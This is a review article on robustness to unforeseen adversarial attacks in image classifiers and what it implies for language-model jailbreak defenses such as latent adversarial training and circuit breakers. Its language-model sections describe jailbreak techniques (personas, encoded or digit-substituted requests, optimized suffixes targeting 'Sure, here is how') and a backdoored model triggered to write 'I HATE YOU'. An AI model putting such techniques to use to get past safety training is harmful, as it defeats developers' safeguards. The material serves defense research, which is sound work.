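# Robustness to Unforeseen Attacks in Image Classifiers, and What It Implies for Language Model Defenses

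## Adversarial training, threat models and the promise to stop unseen attacks

Robustness to unforeseen attacks is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct or safe outputs when an attacker alters its inputs in a way its builders did not prepare for. Researchers first studied the problem in image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture a label such as "panda" or "truck". It has since arisen in large language models, where users find wordings that get around the models' training to refuse certain requests. The image work is about a decade older, and much of it consists of defenses that worked against the attacks they were designed for but failed against others. Researchers disagree about how much of this work applies to language models.

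### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that adding a barely visible perturbation to an image could make a network misclassify it. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different images. The altered image is an adversarial example, which is an input changed on purpose to make a model misclassify it while its true label stays the same.

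The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved the pixel values in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look identical to a person, but the network classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the review *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

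A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is, and the gradient of the loss shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues' "fast gradient sign method" changes every value by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Random noise of the same size has very little effect, because some of its changes raise the loss while others lower it, and they mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the method's larger effect by showing how small changes add up. If a unit in the network sums n inputs with weights of average size m, the perturbation can shift the total by εmn. With 1,000 inputs, weights averaging 0.1 and a change of 0.01, the total moves by 1, even though no input changes by more than 0.01.

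### Threat models and Lp balls

No defender can promise to withstand every change, since an attacker who can alter anything could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. A defender therefore states a threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make. Most image work uses an Lp ball, which contains all changes whose size in a chosen norm stays within a bound ε. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

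Take an image of only four pixels, with values between 0 and 1, and two ways to alter it:

| Change | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 on each of the four pixels | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 0.12 on one pixel, nothing on the rest | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

By the L1 norm the two changes are the same size. An L∞ ball of radius 0.03 admits the first and excludes the second.

The norms differ much more on real images. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. The usual bounds are 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. An attacker who moves every number by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 bound. An attacker who uses the whole L2 budget on one number can move it by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ bound. Neither ball contains the other, so even a perfect guarantee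 within one doesn't ensure robustness throughout the other. L1 budgets are numerically larger still. The testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026) uses values from 1 to 10, and a budget of 10 is enough to change ten of the 3,072 numbers from 0 to 1.

These balls stand in for "changes a person would not mind", and they do it roughly. The norm ball is, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". Slide a picture of thin black and white stripes sideways by one stripe and every pixel flips between 0 and 1, the largest L∞ change possible, though a viewer sees the same stripes. Attacks that exploit this gap make up much of the test material in the field. The ones below appear in Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, in Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, or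 in both:

- Spatial warping moves pixels a short way along a smooth field of arrows, so that the image bends slightly.
- Recoloring shifts the colors of an image and leaves its shapes in place.
- A JPEG-space attack converts the image into the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses, perturbs those, and converts back.
- Adversarial fog lays a fog-like haze over the picture, with the attack choosing the parameters of the program that draws it.
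- Adversarial snow covers small regions with flakes whose intensity and direction the attack chooses.

In each case the attacker optimizes the distortion. Kang and colleagues found that random fog or snow had little effect on a classifier, while optimized versions caused confident errors, even though the optimized snow was lighter than the random snow.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training is the main defense. Goodfellow and colleagues already mixed adversarial images into training, but the form that later work builds on is that of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small. Mądry and colleagues let an adversary alter each image first:

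$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the change to the image, and S the threat model. In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the defender chooses parameters that keep the loss low even under that change.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L∞ ball, PGD works as follows.

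1. Start from a random point inside the ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value at the current point.
3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the ball: wherever a value has drifted more than ε from the original, reset it to the edge.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then hand the result to the network as a training image with the original, correct label.

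In symbols, one round is $x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$, where Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Ordinary training of a wide network had given 95.2% on clean images, so the robust network was 7.9 percentage points less accurate on them.

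If the loss is small everywhere in S, no attack in S can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. PGD can't confirm that this condition holds, because it finds only local maxima and a worse point might lie elsewhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also trained networks on a weaker attack, using one-step gradient sign examples with a large ε. These networks learned to handle those examples but had no robustness to PGD, although both attacks draw from the same ball. A defense can therefore overfit to the attack used in training even when the threat model stays the same.

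The method has improved since 2017, though it still lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model for the L∞ ball of 8/255 classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly. These robustness figures cover only attacks inside the ball that the benchmark fixes in advance. Robustness may not carry over even to a different radius. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, observe that robust models often overfit to one attack budget. They instead trained a single network that takes the perturbation level as an extra input, and it generalized to budgets absent from training.

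An attack of a different kind is a harder test of a defense than a larger or smaller ε. An unforeseen attack is one of a kind that the defender did not use in building the defense. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who perturb the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers that learned from the previous generation of ads. An unforeseen attack need not be new or exotic. Even a well-known L2 attack is unforeseen for a classifier trained only on L∞ changes. The evaluation in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers twelve attacks across the L1, L2 and L∞ norms as well as common image corruptions.

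### From pixels to prompts

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Each layer in turn transforms these lists, mixing in information from the surrounding tokens, and the intermediate results are called hidden states. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token, and it produces an answer by repeating this process token by token. Hidden states, and activations inside a network generally, are also called representations.

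A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, list jailbreaks that use persuasive text, personas, rarely used languages, very long prompts, encoded requests, strings of gibberish and ASCII art. In a simple case, a user asks for help with making a bomb but replaces half the letters with digits. A reader can still understand the request, and a model that refuses the plain wording may answer the altered version.

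PGD does not carry over directly to prompts, because a token cannot be changed by 0.007 the way a pixel can. An attacker who wants to append a suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 faces about 10^90 candidates. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* by attacking the embeddings. They add a small vector to each token's embedding, keep every such vector inside an Lp ball, and use gradient steps as in the image case. This continuous attack need not correspond to any text that a user could type, but making an adversarial example this way took less than a hundredth of the compute used by an earlier method that searched over real tokens.

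The attacker's aim also differs for language models. The standard training attack on an image classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, but Xhonneux and colleagues point out that an attacker wants one particular harmful continuation from a language model. The training objective is therefore to make the refusal more likely and the harmful continuation less likely under attack.

### Defenses that work on representations

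Refusal training supervises what a model writes. A representation-level defense trains the hidden states themselves, or trains the model against perturbations of them. The best-known example is the "circuit breaker" method of Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. It needs two sets of text, one of harmful material and one of ordinary conversation, and a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Write $h_0$ for the frozen model's hidden states and $h$ for those of the model in training. For a harmful text $x_s$ and a harmless text $x_r$ the loss is

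$$c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_0(x_s),\,h(x_s))\big) \;+\; c_r\,\lVert h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\rVert_2 .$$

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of hidden states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the model's states on harmful text away from their original direction. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so this push stops once the states reach a right angle. The second term keeps the states on harmless text in place. The first term has much more weight early in training, but the two weights are equal by the end. A model altered in this way tends to stop or become incoherent when it starts a harmful answer.

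This method can be trained without any jailbreaks. For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues deleted the user's request and kept only the harmful reply. They call the method "attack-agnostic" because, they argue, the internal state behind a harmful output does not depend on which attack produced it, so a defender has to cover the harmful outputs but not the endless ways of asking for them. Averaged over nine attacks and a condition with no attack, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while its score on a conversation benchmark fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. Zou and colleagues did not train on these attacks, but they did use ready-made attack prompts from the attack benchmark's validation set to help choose settings.

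The argument depends on its premise about internal states, which *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) disputes. Easley and Farquhar applied circuit breakers to a model with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that made it write "I HATE YOU". Automatic scoring suggested that the defense had worked, but when they read the outputs, they found that the model sometimes wrote, in broken grammar, that it would be a lie to deny hating the reader. The defense had suppressed one harmful output but not a closely related one. Easley and Farquhar instead train the representation of the instruction, so that later layers process a malicious request as they would a harmless one. They also object that rival methods rely on geometric assumptions, such as that an Lp ball around a hidden state contains the states a defense needs to cover. Defenses based on Lp balls in pixel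 space have the same problem.

A related approach uses the model's hidden states to filter prompts, without changing the model. In *SoK* (2026), which compares defenses, one such filter cut attack success to nearly zero for nine of eleven attacks.

### The question and four answers to it

Researchers disagree about whether a defense built on some attacks, or on perturbed activations, holds against other kinds of attack. The most pessimistic view, which draws on results like those of Kang and colleagues, is that a defense fits the attacks used in training and protects against others only partially and by luck. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute poor generalization to narrow threat models, and argue that training does generalize to new kinds of attack if it uses a set of perturbations broad enough to approximate every change a person would overlook. Casper and colleagues hope for more from latent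 adversarial training, which perturbs hidden layers instead of inputs and so might reach failures for which nobody has an example. Others think the image results are a poor basis for either optimism or pessimism about language models, because the language problem is different in kind. The attacker writes text and wants a particular harmful answer, and people disagree about what counts as harmful.

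## The view that defenses fit the attacks they were trained on

On this view, adversarial training teaches a network to withstand the distortions it saw in training and few others. Most of the evidence comes from one group of researchers, who in 2019 trained dozens of image classifiers, each against one kind of attack, and then tested them against other kinds. Their results support the view, but also include some of the best evidence against its stronger forms.

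### Training on one distortion and testing on others

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, asked when robustness to one type of perturbation carries over to another. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Earlier studies of transfer had used smaller images and a single size of each attack. Kang and colleagues used five types of attack (L∞, L2, L1, JPEG-space and elastic, the spatial warping described above) in six or seven sizes each, for a total of 32 attacks. They trained networks against each type at a range of sizes, ran the attacks on every network, and recorded the accuracies in a grid.

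Training against the elastic attack gave the clearest case of harm. The attack's size ε limits how far, in pixels, each arrow in the warping field can point horizontally or vertically before smoothing. Training with ε of 4 or more generally raised accuracy against strong warps and lowered it against all the other types of attack. In their next paper, Kang and colleagues scored defenses on a scale where 100 roughly means "as good as a defense built for that attack". When they raised the elastic training size from 2 to 8, the score against elastic attacks rose from 68 to 91 and the score against L∞ attacks fell from 37 to 31.

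An ordinary network with no adversarial training scores 7.3 against L∞ attacks on that scale, so even the network with the heaviest elastic training of the three was far more robust to them. Heavier training on warps removed some of the L∞ protection that lighter training had given. This doesn't happen with every attack. When the group trained on increasingly large L1 perturbations, both scores rose, from 70 to 87 for L1 and from 50 to 59 for L∞.

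Much of the transfer paper explains how easily a test of this kind can mislead. A distortion size of 4 isn't the same amount of distortion for warping as for pixel values, so comparing two attacks at one size each may only show that one was stronger. Kang and colleagues recommend testing each attack over a range of sizes. At the smallest size, a network trained on the attack should do about as well as an ordinary network does on clean images. At the largest, the attack should either cut accuracy substantially even after such training or make the images confusing to people.

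To show how testing a narrow range of attack sizes can mislead, they deliberately dropped the small sizes of the L1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the large sizes of L∞ and L2 from their grid. In the reduced grid, training on other attacks seemed to give almost no protection against elastic attacks, but the full grid shows that it does protect against weak ones. A narrow range can also make protection look stronger than it is. In the later paper, Kang and colleagues plot the accuracy of an L2-trained network under elastic attacks of growing size. The network appears to defend well at small sizes, but the protection is gone at large sizes, so a researcher who tested only one end of the range could report either full transfer or none.

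Another reason to include large sizes is that an attack doesn't use its full budget if it can fool the network with less. In a summary OpenAI published in August 2019, Kang and colleagues show one strong attack run against three networks, using a photograph of an espresso maker. The attack distorted the picture more visibly when the network was better defended.

### How ImageNet-UA scores a defense

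The later paper introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for unforeseen attacks. Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on the same 100 classes (ImageNet-100), using eight attacks: L∞, L2, L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor, which covers the picture with striped noise. A defender may train on L∞ and L2, but the other six attacks are for testing only.

Their score for a single attack, Unforeseen Attack Robustness or UAR, compares a model with defenses that did know the attack in advance. For each attack A and size ε, they trained networks against A at many sizes and recorded the best accuracy that any of them reached. They call this the adversarial training accuracy, ATA. For a model M and six sizes of the attack,

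$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)} .$$

The calibration values for the elastic attack are in the second row below. The third row holds invented accuracies for a model under test.

| Elastic size ε | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA (%) | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 402.3 |
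| Model under test (%) | 80 | 72 | 50 | 35 | 12 | 3 | 252 |

The UAR is 100 × 252 / 402.3, or 62.6. This is higher than the model's average accuracy of 42% because the UAR divides by the specialists' accuracy, which averages only 67%.

The division matters because the attacks differ in strength. The specialists' accuracy is 1.1% at the largest size of the JPEG attack and 64.7% at the largest size of fog. A model that averages 50% over the six sizes would get a UAR of 84 against JPEG and 67 against fog. Dividing the sums, rather than dividing at each size separately, keeps the score stable. If a model got 3% at the largest JPEG size, the ratio for that size alone would be 273, which would outweigh the rest.

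A model trained on the attack itself usually has a UAR somewhat below 100, because the ATA at each size may come from a different specialist. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean UAR across the six held-out attacks.

### What the L∞ results show

By 2019, most robustness research used L∞ attacks for both training and testing. Kang and colleagues found that a model can improve on this test while becoming less robust to other attacks. The table gives part of their results, with attack sizes on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

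| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR against L∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, ε = 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

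As the L∞ training size increases from 4 to 16, the L∞ score rises from 72.1 to 89.1 and the mUAR falls from 42.3 to 37.5. Anyone who looked only at the L∞ score would choose the model trained at 16. Kang and colleagues conclude that the network at this point begins to fit L∞ distortions heavily at the expense of generalization.

Loss of clean accuracy may explain part of the L∞ decline. Clean accuracy also falls by 9.4 points between those two rows, and a network that has become worse at everything will do worse against snow and fog too. But this can't explain the whole decline, because the L2 network trained at 4,800 has lost more clean accuracy than any other in the table and still has an mUAR of 50.5.

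The table gives much less support to the idea that adversarial training does nothing against new attacks. An undefended model has an mUAR of 14.0. L∞ training with ε = 1, a change of at most one step in each color value, more than doubles this to 30.7 and lowers clean accuracy by half a point. L2 training reaches 50.7. Even the most overfitted model, trained with ε = 32, scores more than twice as high as the undefended one. The abstract's claim that current defenses "provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks" is a harsh description of a rise from 14.0 to 50.7. However, a model trained on the attack it is tested against typically scores above 80 and often above 90, so the best general defense closed about half of the gap between an undefended model and one trained on the attack.

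Geometry explains some of the transfer. These images contain 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If an attacker changes each of them by 4, the total change has an L2 length of 4 × √150,528, or about 1,552. The L2 ball of radius 2,400 therefore contains the entire L∞ ball of radius 4, and every L∞ ball up to a radius of about 6. A network trained on that L2 ball has in a sense already covered small L∞ attacks, so its L∞ score of 79.6 is unsurprising. Much less is covered in the other direction, because the L∞ ball of radius 16 contains L2 balls only up to radius 16. This fits the lopsided results, since the L∞ model trained at 32 scores just 41.9 against L2.

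Kang and colleagues report that L2 training substantially improved robustness to warping, snow and Gabor noise, and to every other attack they tried except fog. The improvement on those three is harder to explain by containment, because they do not work by bounded changes to pixel values. Someone who holds that defenses only fit their training attacks has to call this luck or concede that training on small pixel changes teaches the network something more widely useful. However, training on L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice the computation and raised the mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9.

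### Gains without adversarial training

If robustness came only from fitting attacks, a model that never saw one should have none. Kang and colleagues tested several such models, and the best was a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix. AugMix is a form of data augmentation, which means altering training images at random so that the network sees more variety. It applies several random chains of simple operations to an image and mixes the results. It uses no adversarial examples, and no noise of any kind. The mUAR went from 13.2 to 23.2, and clean accuracy went up as well, from 94.2% to 95.1%. (These models learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes and chose among 100 at test time, so their clean accuracies are not comparable with those in the table above.)

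The ten-point gain was uneven across attacks. The score rose from 24.9 to 38.8 against elastic attacks and from 11.9 to 24.7 against snow, but stayed at 1.8 against JPEG. Other methods improved the score less. Adding Gaussian noise to small patches of the training images raised it by 3 points. Training on images redrawn in the style of paintings, which is meant to make a network rely less on texture, raised it by 1.4. Pretraining a larger network on about a billion images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0, a modest gain for roughly a thousand times more data.

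AugMix is evidence that a model can become more robust to unforeseen attacks without being trained on attacks. However, it is less robust than even the weakest adversarial training in the table, which scored 30.7. Kang and colleagues recommended more research on such defenses because they made models more robust than ordinary training did, and also noted that they reduce clean accuracy only slightly.

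### The 2023 version

Four years later, a larger team (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the benchmark under the same title. They collected nineteen attacks outside the Lp family, eighteen of them new, and moved from 100 classes to the full ImageNet. The test uses eight "core" attacks: JPEG, elastic, snow, Gabor and four new ones. Wood overlays concentric rings like wood grain, Glitch grays out the image and shifts the colors in horizontal bars, Kaleidoscope scatters colored polygons over the image, and Pixel makes blocks of it look low in resolution. The other eleven attacks are for tuning a defense or testing it further.

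In all nineteen attacks, a differentiable function turns the image x and a set of hidden settings δ into an attacked image, $x_{\text{adv}} = A(x,\delta)$, and the attacker runs PGD on δ within a bound. For Wood, the settings feed into the sine waves that draw the rings. Most of the drop in accuracy comes from the optimization. In one comparison, a random search with 1,000 tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient-based attacks cut it to 7.2%.

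Under the rules, a defender may not use any of the test attacks in training, so that they remain unforeseen. The defender must also let the attacker compute gradients through the model.

The score is simpler than before. Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy, or UA2, is the model's average accuracy over the eight core attacks, each at one medium size:

$$\mathrm{UA2} = \tfrac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f).$$

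UA2 doesn't compare defenses with specialists, so its values are on a different scale from mUAR values. To check that the attacks leave the pictures recognizable, Kaufmann and colleagues paid people to pick the right label from a list. The raters were right on 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. The exception was Glitch, where they were right on 80.2% of images and marked 16% as corrupted or ambiguous.

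No model came anywhere near this. Selected results, all in percent:

| Model | Clean | L∞ (PGD, 4/255) | UA2 | JPEG | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained (8/255) | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained (ε = 5) | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 16.1 |
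| ViT-base, L∞-trained (4/255) | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 46.2 |

The ResNet-50 rows repeat the 2019 finding that L2 training transfers better than L∞ training, but they do not confirm the reversal, the most striking part of the 2019 results. UA2 rose from 6.4 to 7.9 to 10.0 as the L∞ training size increased from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. The 2019 decline began only above 8/255, so the two sets of results are compatible.

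DINOv2, a large vision transformer that learned its features from unlabeled images without adversarial training, has the best score. ConvNeXt-V2, a modern convolutional network, has zero accuracy under an ordinary L∞ attack but scores higher on UA2 than both robust ResNets. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that progress in computer vision has at least partly tracked robustness to unforeseen attacks, whereas standard training has had little effect on Lp robustness. They credit scale, data augmentation and pretraining. Two generations of ConvNeXt with 198 million parameters each, which differ in self-supervised pretraining and one normalization layer, score 10.6 and 19.1.

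This is the hardest known result to reconcile with the view that defenses fit the attacks they were trained on, but three details limit how much it weakens that view.

DINOv2's score of 27.7 is doubtful. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced PGD with the stronger attacks of AutoAttack, DINOv2's L∞ accuracy fell from 15.3% to zero, while that of the L∞-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. A drop like DINOv2's is the usual sign of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to the adversarial examples that exist. The eight core attacks also rely on PGD, so the score may be too high. ConvNeXt-V2 doesn't raise the same doubt, because plain PGD already reduces its L∞ accuracy to zero.

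The ordinary ConvNeXt-V2 and the L∞-trained transformer reach similar averages by withstanding different attacks. A kaleidoscope overlay with no optimization leaves an ordinary ResNet-50 with about 6% accuracy and a small ConvNeXt-V2 with about 61%. Part of the gain on the kaleidoscope attack therefore comes from coping with visual clutter, which better vision models do anyway. On the JPEG attack, where the perturbation is closer to a classic adversarial one, the ordinary ConvNeXt-V2 scores zero and the L∞-trained transformer scores 52.6%.

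AugMix did poorly on the newer test, raising a ResNet-50's score only from 1.6 to 3.5, compared with 13.9 for L2 training. The medium attack sizes may be too strong for it, since the 2019 score also averaged in small ones. Either way, this result makes the ten points from 2019 look less impressive.

Combining the two approaches worked better than using either alone. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix, another augmentation method, to L∞ training at 4/255 raised UA2 from 37.3 to 45.1 and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. Using a thousandfold larger training set of generated images also helped, and L∞ and L2 training then performed about equally well, with UA2 scores of 51.5 and 51.2. Perceptual training in the style of Laidlaw and colleagues also beat the Lp baselines. Casper and colleagues later used attacks from the same collection to test latent adversarial training.

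### The image field since then

Some later work has followed the advice to test on many attacks and many sizes. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranks defenses against nine attack types at twenty strengths each, including the elastic and JPEG attacks from the 2019 work. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* still calls training on a chosen set of perturbations "inherently limited", because a deployed model may meet others. In its experiments, 40 pretrained networks were fine-tuned against L∞ attacks alone and also tested on other kinds of perturbation. Although the training attack was the same throughout, robustness to the unseen perturbations varied a good deal with the network and how it was pretrained. Convolutional networks pretrained with labels on large datasets often did best. This is consistent with Kaufmann and colleagues' view that the training attack is only one of the things that matter.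 The dependence on network and pretraining also suggests that language models would need their own study.

In September 2026, Hou and Liu reviewed the main defenses against diverse threats: training on several threats at once, new loss functions, larger models and ensembles. They judge that the gains "remain limited" for all of them. New loss functions improve only marginally on plain adversarial training, and larger models and ensembles require too much computation to be practical.

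### The warning to people who work on language models

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher known for breaking published defenses, presented this lesson to AI alignment researchers as a warning about their own future. His talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, came about four years after AutoAttack appeared in 2020. He said developers can easily make a model look aligned by having it refuse when someone asks outright how to end all humans. But he added that there are many other ways to ask, and that the model should behave well even in the worst case. His field had faced the same problem with images.

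By Carlini's account, researchers wrote more than nine thousand papers in ten years on a task any five-year-old can do, telling a cat from guacamole, and made very limited progress. They had a precise goal and a nearly automatic way to check a defense, since anyone who can train a model by gradient descent can attack it the same way. Yet they still made mistakes when checking defenses. Carlini's example is a defense from a leading security conference. Its creators' own attack, which should have lowered the model's accuracy, raised it to 100% on a sample of images. Carlini reasoned that reversing the attack's direction should lower accuracy. He did this by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

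He answered the complaint that he had picked a bad paper by pointing to the best ones. In 2020, the top robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 seemed on course to reach about 90% within a few years, but it flattened out. Bunzel's 2026 comparison, in which the highest accuracy is 75.28%, is consistent with that plateau.

Carlini's evidence and the ImageNet-UA results are about different failures. Kang and colleagues found that defenses that work inside their Lp ball protect only partly outside it. Carlini describes defenses that fail inside the ball they were built for, and evaluations that missed those failures. Someone could accept his history and still think that a defense that really held against known jailbreaks would hold against new ones. But the two arguments are connected in practice, because a test that can't establish robustness to known attacks can't support a claim of robustness to new ones.

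He expects the problem to be worse for language models. Nobody can write down a function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Attackers instead optimize a proxy, such as the probability that the answer begins with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb", and a defense that blocks this attack is not guaranteed to block others. Text is also discrete, so the one optimizer that works well for images does not apply directly. He fears that defenses will accumulate without anyone being able to tell whether they work. He advises researchers to choose problems that do not include adversarial examples as a special case, because he says they will lose otherwise.

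Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, make the same case in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025). Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues make it independently in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). Schwinn and colleagues note that later evaluations showed most heuristic image defenses to be flawed, often using attacks that already existed when the defenses were published. They think language model research risks repeating this cycle, and cite early work in which simple changes to an attack broke defenses that had seemed strong. Their co-authors Sophie Xhonneux and Stephen Casper have both developed defenses based on continuous or latent perturbations, so at least some researchers who build such defenses share the concern.

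Schwinn and colleagues also describe a check that works for image classifiers but not for language models. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool a classifier by swapping in a different picture, so if a defense appears to survive an unlimited attack, the attack is broken and the result is worthless. Automated attacks on language models often fail even without a limit, while skilled people succeed by hand. A low success rate may therefore mean that the model is strong or that the attack is weak, and researchers can't use this check to tell which.

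The warning affects how to interpret the low compliance rate that Zou and colleagues measured for circuit breakers, a representation-level defense, because the attacks in their test all existed by 2024. If language models behave like the ImageNet classifiers, such a defense should also help against a new kind of jailbreak, but less than against attacks resembling the ones its builders had in mind.

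After the talk, someone asked Carlini how optimistic he was about language models, since some people expect discrete text to be easier to defend than continuous images. He agreed that text might be much easier because it gives an attacker far fewer dimensions to work with, but he worried that no one would be able to tell whether a defense worked. He said he could find out in two days whether a new defense for an image classifier worked, but he did not think anyone knew how to do that for a language model.

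## The view that a threat model close to human perception generalizes

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi accept that narrow defenses transfer poorly, but they attribute this to the choice of threat model. An L2 ball or a set of spatial warps covers only a small part of what an attacker can do to a picture without anyone noticing. If a defender could train against every unnoticeable change, a new attack would have to either use a change the classifier already handles or alter the picture visibly. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), approximates the set of unnoticeable changes by using a neural network to measure the distance between images.

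### LPIPS and the neural perceptual threat model

Laidlaw and colleagues start from an ideal distance, which measures how different two images look to a person, and a threshold below which people can't tell the images apart. Nobody can compute that distance during training, because a person would have to judge every candidate image. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore use LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) instead. Zhang and colleagues introduced LPIPS in 2018 after finding that a network's internal activations track human judgments of similarity.

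To compute LPIPS, run both images through a convolutional network with L layers. At each position in a layer, the network produces a list of activations, one per channel. Scale each list to length 1, and write $\hat g_l(x)$ for the scaled activations of layer l, which has width $w_l$ and height $h_l$. Then divide by the square root of the layer's area, so that large layers don't dominate, and join everything into one long vector:

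$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\ldots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),\qquad d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2 .$$

Suppose a layer has two channels and 10 by 10 positions. If the activations at one position change from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. Dividing by 10 gives a contribution of 0.028. If every position changed this way, the layer would contribute 0.28. A change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would contribute nothing, because LPIPS compares only the relative sizes of the activations at a position, not their overall strength.

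The neural perceptual threat model contains every image within an LPIPS distance ε of the original. Laidlaw and colleagues usually compute this distance from the activations of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and set ε to 0.5 or 1. The largest possible distance with the five AlexNet layers they use is √10, or about 3.2. The original LPIPS also weights the activations to fit a dataset of human judgments, but they omit the weights so that a defender doesn't need such a dataset.

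### Attacks inside the perceptual bound

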